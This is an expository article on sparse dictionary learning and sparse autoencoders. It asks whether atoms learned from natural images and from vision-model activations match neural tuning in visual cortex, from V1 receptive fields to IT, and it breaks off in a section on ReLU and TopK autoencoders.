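# Sparse dictionary learning for visual features, and whether the features match those in visual cortex

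## What sparse atoms are, and what it would mean for them to match the brain

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each item in a dataset as the sum of a few patterns learned from the dataset itself. The items may be patches of photographs, the internal activity of an artificial neural network, or recordings from a brain. Researchers can therefore learn one set of patterns from a vision model and another from the visual cortex of an animal or person who looked at similar pictures, then check whether the two sets correspond. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned patterns from natural images that resembled those that cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to most strongly. Interest returned in the 2020s, when people began using the same mathematics to try to work out what artificial networks compute.

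### Activations, atoms and codes

A vision model is a stack of layers of simple units, the artificial counterparts of neurons. When the model processes a photograph, each unit in a layer produces one number, its activation, and the layer's activations together form a vector. This vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a layer of 500 units turns each photograph into a point in a 500-dimensional space. Neuroscientists picture recordings the same way, using each neuron's firing rate instead of a unit's activation.

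An atom is a direction in that space, which means a fixed pattern of relative activity across the units. The dictionary is the full set of atoms. For a given photograph, the sparse code lists how much of each atom it takes to rebuild the activation vector, and nearly all the entries are zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation vector, D the dictionary and z the code. Most dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning they contain more atoms than the space has dimensions, perhaps 4,000 atoms for 500 units.

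An overcomplete dictionary can rebuild the same vector in many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing between codes. The usual rule is to minimise the sum of the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − Dz‖², and a penalty on the code. Ideally the penalty would count the nonzero entries, but an optimiser cannot reduce a count gradually, because lowering a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.49 leaves it unchanged. Most methods therefore penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖z‖₁, multiplied by a constant that sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Each atom must also have length 1. Otherwise the optimiser could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by using tiny coefficients on very long atoms. Older algorithms solve this optimisation problem separately for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE), now common in work on large models, is a small network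 with an encoder that produces the code in one step.

An atom is a pattern of activity, and a feature is the property of images that the atom responds to, such as fur or a vertical edge. Some authors define "feature" more strictly than others. Barez and colleagues want a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive, so that turning it up or down should change what the model does.

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that the activations for different features add together, which is surprising in a network with many nonlinear steps. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this directly on a standard image model. They added its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the vector for a picture containing both. The two were close, and the same held for photographs of a dog, a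 cat and the pair together. Across ten further examples, the effect was clear in the model's activations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples in one model don't establish a general rule, and Barez and colleagues list cases in which additive directions describe a network badly, such as when several features interact. They treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

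### From V1 to IT

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual area at the back of the head, and then follow two routes. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes the dorsal stream as a fast route for motion and coarse detail, and the ventral stream as a slower route for colour, fine detail and object recognition. Comparisons with vision models mostly concern the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

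Receptive fields, the parts and patterns of the visual image that alter a neuron's firing, change along the way. A V1 neuron typically responds to an edge at one angle in one small spot. Some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary at a particular place on the object, such as a bulge on its right side. In IT, the fields are large and neurons respond most to complex shapes. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes the area's activity as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the trend as ending in "concept cells", which respond to one particular object more or less regardless of how it looks.

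### How researchers record from cortex

An electrode placed beside a neuron records the time of each spike to the millisecond. Arrays of electrodes record dozens to thousands of neurons at once within a small part of the brain, usually in monkeys or mice. In calcium imaging, researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires, and they film the glow through a microscope. This can record thousands of neighbouring cells and shows where each one is, but the glow fades slowly and tracks the spikes only indirectly.

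Most of the data on people come from functional MRI (fMRI) because it needs no surgery. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel is often about 2 mm across and pools hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel that responds to both faces and houses may contain cells that each respond to both, or two intermingled populations, one that prefers faces and one that prefers houses. The pooled signal looks the same in either case. An atom in voxel space is therefore a pattern across patches of tissue, and it doesn't show how single neurons are tuned.

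Much of the human work draws on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which Allen and colleagues published in 2022. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* describes how the data were collected. Eight people each spent 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner and saw 9,000 to 10,000 different colour photographs. Each picture appeared for three seconds while the viewer looked at the centre and did a memory task on the pictures. The voxels were 1.8 mm across, and the scanner measured the brain every 1.6 seconds. Each person completed 22,000 to 30,000 trials, so most pictures appeared more than once, which lets analysts average out some of the noise.

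*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports a total of 73,000 pictures. All eight people saw the same 1,000, and the rest were different for each person. This suits dictionary learning well, because each person's atoms can be learned from thousands of images, and the shared 1,000 can be used to compare people with each other or with a model. The photographs all come from COCO, a public collection of scenes containing common objects, so things that are rare in COCO will rarely turn up as atoms.

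### Neurons with one meaning, and neurons with several

The idea that the single neuron is the unit to study goes back to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, and Horace Barlow applied it to perception in 1972. According to Barlow's single-neuron doctrine, each sensory neuron encodes a feature that is meaningful by itself. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) trace the evidence to the 1950s, when physiologists found cells that fired reliably to dots on a contrasting background and others that fired to lines of a particular orientation and width. The standard model of the ventral stream grew from these findings. In this model, each stage combines simple features from the previous stage, until single neurons represent a hand or a friend's face.

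The doctrine was always an idealisation. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, describe the typical V1 cell by a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaks at the cell's preferred orientation. A cell that prefers vertical lines therefore fires equally to lines tilted 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, and other cells are needed to tell the two apart. Mixed selectivity is a harder problem. Many neurons, in brains and in models, respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated features. Researchers who study artificial networks call such neurons polysemantic.

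Superposition is one explanation. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, and the visual world contains far more nameable things than any layer has units. A network could still store the extra features along overlapping directions, but a readout along one direction would then also pick up part of any feature stored along a neighbouring one. This interference is rare if only a few features are present in any image.

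Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how well two features can be decoded from a single unit. The unit's value is +1 when only feature A is present, −1 when only feature B is present, and 0 when neither is present or when both are and cancel out. A decoder that reads positive values as A and negative values as B is wrong only when both are present. If each feature appears independently in 1 per cent of images, this decoder accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each. A linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear readout therefore does not prove that a feature is missing, and nonlinear methods such as sparse coding can recover what it misses.

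However, mixed selectivity does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each represented by its own neuron, and rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic units can arise in training even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and that dictionary learning can return sensible features even without superposition. They still class superposition as a hypothesis.

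### A worked example

Klindt and colleagues (2023) illustrate the idea with two neurons and three kinds of image. For example, a horse might produce the activity (1, 0), a cat (0, 1) and a car (0.71, 0.71). These three vectors are the atoms, and each has length 1. The first neuron responds to horses, the second to cats, and both respond less strongly to cars. Both neurons therefore have mixed selectivity, and three features share two dimensions.

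Now suppose the two neurons' activity is (0.71, 0.71). This could be one car, a weak horse plus a weak cat at 0.71 each, or any blend of these two readings. All of them rebuild the activity perfectly, so reconstruction error cannot separate them. The sparsity penalty is lowest for the car, whose coefficients sum to 1 rather than the 1.41 for the horse and cat, so the method returns the car.

The table sets this case beside two others, with rounded figures.

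| In the image | Activity | Reading that uses the car atom | Reading without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car | (0.71, 0.71) | car 1; sum 1 | horse 0.71, cat 0.71; sum 1.41 |
| A horse and a car | (1.71, 0.71) | horse 1, car 1; sum 2 | horse 1.71, cat 0.71; sum 2.41 |
| A horse and a cat | (1, 1) | car 1.41; sum 1.41 | horse 1, cat 1; sum 2 |

In the last row, the penalty gives the wrong answer, and a horse standing next to a cat is read as a strongly active car. The activity can't reveal the mistake because both readings fit it exactly. The method assumes that horses and cats rarely appear together, but in this image they do. Every sparse code relies on assumptions of this kind about the images. Larger networks have more room to keep features distinct, so two readings fit the same activity less often, but the method still needs these assumptions to choose between them when they do.

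### What "match" can mean

Suppose someone has learned one dictionary from a vision model and another from recordings of cortex. The weakest claim is that both contain the same kinds of feature, such as edges at various angles and something for faces. One can check this by comparing the two dictionaries' maximally exciting images, the images that drive each atom hardest. The claim is modest because both systems deal with the same visual world, and edges are so common in photographs that quite different methods will find them.

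A one-to-one match between individual directions or units is a much stronger claim. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) distinguish weak from strong alignment. Under weak alignment, weighted sums of one system's units, plus constants, reproduce the activity of the other's units. Under strong alignment, each unit in one system has a counterpart in the other, up to relabelling and a change of scale. Researchers commonly predict each neuron or voxel from a weighted sum of model units, which tests for something close to weak alignment.

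The horse, car and cat show how different these are. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees puts the car at (1, 0), the cat at (0.71, 0.71) and the horse at (0.71, −0.71). The rotation preserves every distance and angle, and a linear map can undo it, so weak alignment is perfect. But the neuron that responded most to horses now responds most to cars, and the second neuron would have to fire at a negative rate for horses, which is impossible. Limits like that are one reason to suspect that a brain cannot use just any set of axes.

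Finally, two systems could share only a coding principle. A mouse's cortex and a model trained on satellite photographs might both pack many features into few neurons and use only a handful at a time, without having any features in common. Evidence for a shared principle has to come from statistics of the code, such as how many atoms are active at once, rather than from resemblances between atoms. Similarly, finding the same kinds of features in two systems is weak evidence that their directions match, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, one can read a feature's value out of a network without having identified the direction along which the network stores it.

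### Three positions

Klindt and colleagues argued in 2023 that brains and models carry shared sparse features in superposition, with meaningful directions that run between neurons rather than along single ones. They offered recordings from visual cortex as suggestive evidence that this is true of brains. Their 2025 paper supplies the theory. Images arise from a large number of hidden variables, few of them active at once. A network trained to classify images ends up encoding those variables linearly in fewer dimensions, and sparse coding can then recover them, in arbitrary order. If the same held for a brain, its dictionary and the model's should agree because both would have recovered the same variables. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the world has one correct list of variables to recover, which Klindt and colleagues call somewhat controversial.

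Others think that the tuning of individual neurons is itself privileged, so rotating the representation would lose something even if it preserved every distance. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, conclude that neural tuning is not arbitrary, although methods that look only at the whole population implicitly allow it to be. They find the axes consistent across individuals, across artificial networks, and between networks and brains. They also see practical advantages in such axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. Yamins and Nayebi argue from theory that a hard enough task has so few economical solutions that two networks which agree weakly must also agree strongly.

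The remaining position is that brains and models share an overall geometry, while the particular atoms reflect the method or the images. Kriegeskorte and Wei provide the mathematics for this position, though they recommend studying tuning and geometry together. They define the geometry by the distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli. The neurons' tuning determines these distances, but many differently tuned sets of neurons produce the same ones. Because the distances don't identify individual neurons' contributions, they can be compared between individuals, species and models. On this view, a dictionary is one choice of axes among many, determined by the penalty and photographs the researcher picked. Two dictionaries might then agree simply because they were learned from the same photographs. The shared geometry is also open to dispute. Barez and colleagues note that recent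 work has found the usual evidence for convergence between models, which relies on similarity measures, to be fragile.

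## Learning atoms from natural images and comparing them with V1

Olshausen and Field made the oldest comparison between learned atoms and the brain, without using an artificial network. They learned their 1996 dictionary from the pixels of small patches of photographs, so each atom was a small picture. They compared the atoms with the receptive fields of simple cells, V1 neurons that roughly add up the light and dark falling on different parts of their fields. In this interpretation, each cell stands for one atom, and the cell's activity is that atom's coefficient.

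### The objective and the learning rule

For a patch x, a dictionary D and a code z, the algorithm minimises

E = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ c(zᵢ)

Here c is the penalty on a single coefficient and λ is the trade-off constant. The sum of the coefficients' absolute values is called the ℓ1 penalty, and the number of nonzero coefficients is called the ℓ0 penalty.

Both D and z are unknown, so the algorithm alternates between them. Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, set out the two steps. In the coding step the dictionary stays fixed. The algorithm nudges the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, sets the small ones to zero, and repeats until the code settles. In the learning step the code stays fixed and the dictionary changes by

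ΔD = η(x − Dz)zᵀ

where η is a small learning rate. The bracket holds the residual, meaning whatever the reconstruction missed. The update adds a little of the residual to each atom in proportion to that atom's coefficient, so atoms that played no part in the reconstruction stay as they were. The algorithm then rescales every atom to length 1 and moves on to more patches.

Olshausen and Field's atoms started as random noise and became localised, oriented and band-pass, meaning that each occupied a small part of the patch, had light and dark stripes at one angle, and matched only a limited range of stripe widths. Physiologists describe simple cells in the same terms, and usually model their fields with a Gabor function, a striped wave that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. The objective has no term for edges or stripes. Striped atoms emerge because they can describe photographs with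 few coefficients. A dictionary of single pixels would need a coefficient for every pixel along an edge, and a dictionary of gratings that fill the patch would need many gratings that cancel everywhere except at the edge. A single short striped atom at the right angle can represent most of the edge.

Before learning atoms from photographs, researchers apply a whitening filter because coarse patterns in natural images have far more contrast than fine ones. The filter evens out this difference and roughly imitates the retina.

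Olshausen and Field (1997) turned to overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than input dimensions, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. V1 also has far more neurons than inputs. Rentzeperis and colleagues cite macaque estimates that about 30 neurons of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, feed a block of V1 containing about 3,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons. Models typically have only one to six atoms per input dimension, to limit computation.

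### Inference by competition

A computer can solve the coding step with general-purpose software, but a cortex would have to do it with neurons. The locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell and colleagues devised, is a network that could. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, used it to simulate V1. Each unit m has an internal state uₘ, comparable to a neuron's membrane voltage, which changes over time according to

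τ duₘ/dt = −uₘ + dₘ·x − Σ (dₘ·dₙ)zₙ

where dₘ is the unit's atom, τ is a time constant and the sum runs over all the other units n. The unit's output zₘ is zero while uₘ is below λ, and uₘ − λ once it is above.

The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero. The second measures how well the patch matches the atom, and drives the unit. The sum represents competition between units. Each active unit inhibits every other unit by its own output multiplied by the overlap between their atoms. Units whose atoms do not overlap have no effect on each other, and if the overlap is negative, the active unit excites the other instead. When the states settle, the outputs minimise the ℓ1 objective.

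The horse, cat and car atoms from the worked example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), illustrate the process. If λ is 0.1 and the input is a car, the car unit receives a drive of 1 and the other two receive 0.71 each. The car unit settles at an output of 0.9, which subtracts 0.64 from the states of the other units and leaves both at 0.07, below the threshold. The horse and cat units therefore don't respond, although the input matches their atoms fairly well.

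Because of this dependence on other units, an atom differs from the receptive field that an experimenter would measure. The atom is the pattern a unit adds to the reconstruction, while the receptive field describes how the image changes the unit's activity, which depends on the rest of the dictionary. The two can differ even in a two-pixel patch with no sparsity penalty. Suppose the only atoms are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Rebuilding a patch (x₁, x₂) requires a coefficient of x₁ − x₂ for the first atom and 1.41x₂ for the second. The first atom is zero at the second pixel, but light there lowers its coefficient, so an experimenter would map its receptive field as (1, −1).

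A penalty also makes the field vary with the stimulus, because different stimuli activate different competitors. How much this matters depends on the dictionary's size. Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, trained 200 atoms on image patches reduced to 200 dimensions. The atoms ended up nearly at right angles to each other, so the units behaved much like plain filters. In highly overcomplete dictionaries, by contrast, the nonlinear effects of competition dominate.

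For very simple stimuli, the difference between a unit's atom and its receptive field can still be small. Zhu and Rozell mapped their model units with isolated dots, as a physiologist might, and report that the result supported treating each atom as a receptive field, though they do not show the maps. Most comparisons with V1 use the same simplification and compare atoms directly with recorded receptive fields.

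### Ringach's objection and the replies

Dario Ringach compared simple cells in macaques with filters learned by independent component analysis (ICA), a close relative of sparse coding that learns no more filters than the input has dimensions and makes their outputs as independent as possible. Hunter and Hibbard (2016) report in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* that Ringach found the learned components responded to a narrower range of orientations and stripe widths than the cells did. Narrowly tuned filters have several parallel stripes, but many real receptive fields have only one or two, and some are round blobs with no preferred orientation.

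In *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013) call these blobs globular fields and regard them as the most significant qualitative mismatch. They suggest that physiologists had overlooked cells with such fields because they searched with bars and gratings, which are poor stimuli for finding a cell that prefers a spot. Reverse correlation, which reconstructs a field from the varied stimuli that came before each spike, revealed such cells in macaques, ferrets and mice. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* states that fields without a preferred orientation occur in every layer of V1.

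Rehn and Sommer responded by changing their network's sparsity cost to limit the number of active atoms instead of their summed activity. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports that their network learned small blobs, Gabor-like fields and long edge detectors that agreed quantitatively with the macaque recordings. Olshausen kept an ℓ1 penalty and obtained the broader tuning that ICA had missed. With at least four atoms per pixel, ℓ1 dictionaries show the same variety of shapes as Rehn and Sommer's, but as of 2011 nobody had compared them quantitatively with the recordings.

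Neither network could easily learn in a brain. The learning rule uses the residual, which depends on every active atom, and a single synapse doesn't have that information. Zylberberg and colleagues designed a spiking network, SAILnet, whose rules use only information available at the synapse or cell being adjusted. The connection from a pixel to a unit strengthens when both are active. Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together more often than independent units would, and each unit raises or lowers its own threshold to stay near a target firing rate. Zylberberg and colleagues prove that, if activity is sparse and uncorrelated, the rule for the pixel connections approximates the residual rule when averaged over several images.

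One sparse coding network had 1,536 units, trained on patches of 256 pixels, and encoded each patch with an average of 75 spikes. Its receptive fields were compared with 250 macaque fields from Ringach by fitting Gabor functions to both, which succeeded for 299 model fields and 116 macaque fields. When the length and width of each field were plotted, measured in stripes, the model's fields spanned the whole region that the macaque's occupied. This answers the complaint that sparse coding cannot produce the right shapes. However, the comparison excludes more than half the macaque fields, and the proportions of different shapes could still differ greatly between the model and the macaque.

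Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, found a way to keep all 250 macaque fields in the comparison. For each macaque field, they shifted, rotated and rescaled every field from a 250-unit SAILnet to find the closest match. As a benchmark, they did the same using the other 249 macaque fields. The model fields matched the macaque fields less well than the macaque fields matched each other, by a small but statistically significant amount. The test compares shape strictly but ignores a field's angle, position and size, and it allows one model unit to be the best match for many cells. They left testing rival dictionaries to later work.

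Bornschein and colleagues pointed out that the linear models with many globular fields relied on a hand-set sparsity or on particular combinations of sparsity and dictionary size, while most others produced few or none. They suspected that this was because linear models assume that the parts of an image add. When one branch crosses in front of another, it hides the branch behind, so their brightnesses don't sum. They therefore compared a model that adds its atoms with one that keeps, at each pixel, only the active atom with the largest absolute value. Both models estimated their sparsity and noise from the images, so neither had to be set by hand.

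The occlusion model produced many more globular fields in every experiment and control, in a proportion close to that in the macaque data. The number of units made little difference. The kind of whitening changed the proportions in both models, so any match with V1 depends partly on how one imitates the retina. *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* (Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea by letting each active atom vary in strength. On images full of occlusions, this model recovered edge-like parts close to those that had generated the images, which a linear model failed to do at any level of sparsity.

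Several changes to the original method can produce V1's range of shapes, so we cannot tell from the shapes alone which, if any, the cortex uses. For example, Rentzeperis and colleagues trained dictionaries on 137 natural photographs with various penalties and compared them at equal sparsity. A penalty close to ℓ0 reconstructed the patches about five times better than ℓ1 did, and ℓ1 needed a dictionary ten times larger to match it. Yet both penalties produced fields like those in V1. The researchers favour ℓ0 for the cortex on grounds of efficiency rather than the recorded fields, because a few neurons firing vigorously seem to use less energy than many firing weakly.

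Other mismatches involve both eyes. When researchers apply ICA to pairs of photographs taken from two viewpoints, each component has one field for each eye. Hunter and Hibbard report that the two fields are offset only by whole or half multiples of the component's stripe spacing, a restriction that recordings from mammals don't show. They also tried a richer method that pooled pairs of filters into 200 units resembling complex cells, the V1 cells that tolerate small shifts of a pattern. After training on 500,000 patches from 139 image pairs, these units still detected features only near the distance at which the two eyes' views line up. Both methods used limited numbers of filters, so the result counts more against ICA than against highly overcomplete sparse coding.

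### Responses to what surrounds the field

A V1 cell's response to a bar or grating also depends on what surrounds the stimulus, even when the surroundings alone would not make the cell fire. Zhu and Rozell asked whether competition between atoms could explain these context effects. They learned a dictionary with four atoms per input dimension, chose 72 units whose receptive fields fell well inside the patch, and used them to simulate published experiments. They used one set of parameters for all the main results.

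One such effect is end-stopping, in which a cell responds less once a bar grows longer than its receptive field. In the model, the direct drive from the bar levels off when the bar outgrows the atom, while inhibition from other units keeps rising. Most of that inhibition comes from units whose fields overlap the first unit's field and lie along the same line, because they represent the long bar more efficiently. A plain filter followed by a threshold could not produce end-stopping, since the extra length falls outside its field.

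The numbers below compare other effects. The surround facilitation ratio is the best response with a surrounding grating divided by the response to the central grating alone. The mask ratio is the response to a grating with a perpendicular grating on top, divided by the response to the first grating alone.

| Measure | Cortex | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in surround suppression between low and high contrast, mean | 0.06 (macaque) | 0.02 |
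| Preferred grating size at low contrast divided by size at high contrast | 2.3 (a typical published value) | 1.16 |
| Surround facilitation, median, high contrast | 1.44 (macaque) | 1.15 |
| Surround facilitation, median, low contrast | 1.71 (macaque) | 1.31 |
| Slope of orientation-tuning width against contrast, mean | 0.002 (ferret) | 0.032 |
| Response with mask, low contrast | 0.11 (cat) | 0.59 |
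| Response with mask, high contrast | 0.71 (cat) | 0.95 |

The effects go in the same direction in the model as in real neurons, but several are much weaker in the model. At low contrast, the mask removes 89 per cent of the response in cats and 41 per cent in the model. Zhu and Rozell partly attribute this difference to the fact that real neurons' responses level off at high contrast, while their units' responses keep increasing.

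The fit also depends on stopping the competition early. The simulation presented each stimulus for about a thirtieth of a second, too short for the network to settle fully. When Zhu and Rozell let it settle, an unrealistically large share of units showed complete surround suppression, so an exact solution to the sparse coding objective matches V1 less well than an incomplete one. They conclude that the objective accounts for why the effects exist, and the timing for how they vary across the population. They acknowledge that a predictive coding model with different goals reproduces most of the same effects in single units, although its users had not shown the same variety across a population. Context effects are therefore good evidence that V1 units compete to represent an image, but weaker evidence that the purpose of the competition is sparsity.

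### The objection from development

Berkes and colleagues recorded from small groups of V1 neurons in awake young ferrets watching natural films, and found that the neurons' responses became less sparse with age. This is the opposite of what one might expect if V1 learns a sparse code. Comparing the ferrets' development with learning in a model is reasonable because, as Zylberberg and DeWeese note, orientation and direction tuning in ferret V1 sharpen during the same period.

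Zylberberg and DeWeese replied with simulations. They measured sparseness in three ways: the share of units that are inactive for an image, how concentrated the response to an image is in a few units, and how concentrated a unit's responses are on a few images. To imitate the ferret recordings, they summed the activity of random groups of eight units. One SAILnet began with high firing thresholds and strong inhibition, and all three measures fell as it learned. An otherwise identical network began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, and all three rose. The two networks ended with very similar sparseness and similar receptive fields.

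Zylberberg and DeWeese saw the same behavior in Olshausen and Field's original program when they changed only the starting size of its atoms. Small atoms need large coefficients, which the penalty discourages, so few units stay active. As the atoms grow during training, more units become active and sparseness falls. When the atoms start large, many units are active at first and sparseness rises as the atoms shrink. In each case, the model's settings determine the final sparseness, and the starting point determines whether the network approaches it from above or below.

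The reply shows that falling sparseness does not rule out sparse coding, because the trend is weak evidence about the objective. For the same reason, rising sparseness in ferrets would not have confirmed the theory. The simulations also don't establish that young ferrets begin with unusually high thresholds or strong inhibition, which would need separate measurements. Berkes and colleagues had found that correlations between V1 neurons increase with age, which fits poorly with models such as SAILnet that reduce them. Zylberberg and DeWeese accept this as some evidence for other theories of V1, but note that those theories had not yet accounted for the shapes of simple-cell fields.

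### Predicting macaque neurons from a dictionary

In *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse-coding filters help to predict neurons' responses, which visual resemblance to receptive fields does not establish. They used calcium recordings from the upper layers of V1 in two awake macaques. One monkey saw 9,500 black-and-white patterns, made by varying 138 basic shapes such as bars, curves, corners and crosses, and the other saw half of them. After excluding neurons that responded to too few patterns, they modelled 781 neurons in monkey A and 632 in monkey E.

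The researchers learned 64 small filters from natural photographs by convolutional sparse coding, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. The set included edges, corners, curves and centre-surround spots. They then built a small network to predict each neuron's responses. Its first layer contained 24 of these filters, which were kept fixed, and training adjusted only the weights on their outputs across the image. Comparison networks used Gabor filters in the first layer or learned their own filters from the neuron's responses. Each network was scored by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to 1,900 patterns not used in training.

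In monkey A, the sparse-code filters reached an average of 0.453. Gabor filters reached 0.377, and adding three centre-surround filters raised that to 0.395. A network that learned four filters, with the same number of fitted parameters as the sparse-code network, scored 0.414. One that learned nine, with twice as many fitted parameters, scored 0.448, not significantly different from the sparse-code result. The fixed filters also needed less data. With half the training set, their score fell by 3.3 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for the network that learned nine.

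As one would expect, the sparse-code filters had the greatest advantage over the Gabor filters for neurons that prefer complex shapes. An earlier study of the same recordings had put about 40 per cent of the neurons in this class, because no single bar or edge drove them to half their peak response. In monkey A, the sparse-code filters scored 0.408 and the Gabor filters 0.319 for these neurons, compared with 0.424 and 0.389 for neurons that responded well to simple orientations. Monkey E showed the same pattern.

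Two features of the design limit what this implies about V1. The fitted networks use the dictionary's shapes but leave out the competition between atoms, so they don't test sparse inference. The test patterns also look much like the learned filters. When Wu and colleagues fitted their models to one monkey's responses to natural images, the difference between the sparse-code and Gabor models no longer separated the two classes of neuron. They suggest that they may have used too few natural images to reveal the complex tuning, or that the artificial patterns had given a biased picture of what the neurons prefer.

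The result most relevant to whether the features match V1 came when they varied the dictionary. They discarded noisy and redundant filters, which left 35, and drew 20 random sets of 24. These sets and the full 35 averaged 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Any two sets of 24 must share at least 13 filters, so this shows that many individual filters are dispensable, but it doesn't show that entirely different dictionaries would do equally well. Filters from AlexNet, an early image-classification network, predicted responses less well than the sparse-code filters but better than Gabors.

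Individual filters are replaceable because the fitting procedure can recombine them. For example, the procedure can describe a neuron that prefers corners with one corner filter, or with two edge filters that meet at a right angle. If both descriptions predict the neuron's responses equally well, a large weight on the corner filter is no reason to think that the neuron has a corner detector among its inputs. Wu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and treat the filters as a basis that spans the components of the receptive fields, not as the components. Their study therefore supports a match between the range of shapes in a natural-image dictionary and the range that V1 neurons respond to, which is close to what Yamins and Nayebi call weak alignment. It provides no evidence that any particular atom has a counterpart in the cortex, because different dictionaries predict the responses equally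 well and a one-to-one match could hold for only some of them.

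## Training a dictionary on a vision model's activations

Olshausen and Field learned atoms from pixels, but their method works on any large set of vectors. To study a vision model, researchers run it on many photographs, save the activations at one layer, and learn a dictionary from them. These atoms are directions in activation space, so researchers can't interpret them by viewing them directly, as they can with the small striped patches learned from pixels. Instead, they look at the images that activate each atom. The atoms they get depend on choices about the model, the data and the autoencoder.

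### Choosing the layer and the vectors

The choice of layer limits which kinds of feature a dictionary can find. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports mostly low-level features such as colours and lines in early layers, and more object parts and whole objects in late ones. Convolutional networks show the same progression. It therefore makes more sense to compare V1 with an early layer and IT with a late one.

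A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, so each layer produces a grid of activation vectors. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained further to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and saves the output of its last stage. That output is a 7 × 7 grid with 768 units at each position, so each photograph gives 49 vectors.

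A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and represents each as a vector called a patch token. Its layers repeatedly update the tokens, partly by passing information between them. Many models also have a summary token, which gathers information from the whole image. Patch tokens show where a feature is, while the summary token is closer to the model's final decision. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries on the two kinds of token. They could then trace an atom of the summary token back to a small set of patch atoms, which sometimes had quite different activation patterns.

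One can also average the vectors over all positions to get one vector per photograph. This suits fMRI, because the scanner measures a response to the whole picture, but it makes the code less sparse. With a dog in one corner and a car in another, each patch needs atoms for only one of them, while the average needs atoms for both. Small objects can also disappear, because a feature present in one of 200 patches has only a 200th of its strength in the average. Encoding each patch and then averaging the codes avoids both problems.

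Some tokens contain little information about the part of the image they come from. Transformers can reuse background patches for internal computation, which gives those patches unusually long vectors, and some newer models have extra "register" tokens for this purpose. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) separates the longest 2.37 per cent of patch vectors in one layer of DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images, and trains different autoencoders on the long vectors, the ordinary patches and the registers. Long vectors contribute heavily to squared error, so these few tokens could take up many of the atoms in a shared dictionary.

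Most positions in a photograph, such as plain background, barely activate the network, so Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, had too many short activation vectors. To save computation, Gorton sampled ten positions per image and favoured those with large activations. A dictionary learned this way has more atoms for strong features and fewer for faint ones, so it partly reflects the sampling.

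### ReLU and TopK autoencoders

The original form of SAE computes the code z and the reconstruction x̂ of an activation vector x as

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of D are the atoms. W holds one row of encoder weights for each atom, and b and c are constant offsets. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each row of W, adds an offset, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together by gradient descent. As in older methods, most people fix every atom's length at 1. Gorton let the lengths vary and multiplied each coefficient by its atom's length, which has the same effect.

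A TopK autoencoder sets the number of active atoms directly:

z = TopK(W(x − c))

x̂ = Dz + c

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This makes the code sparse, so training minimises only the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

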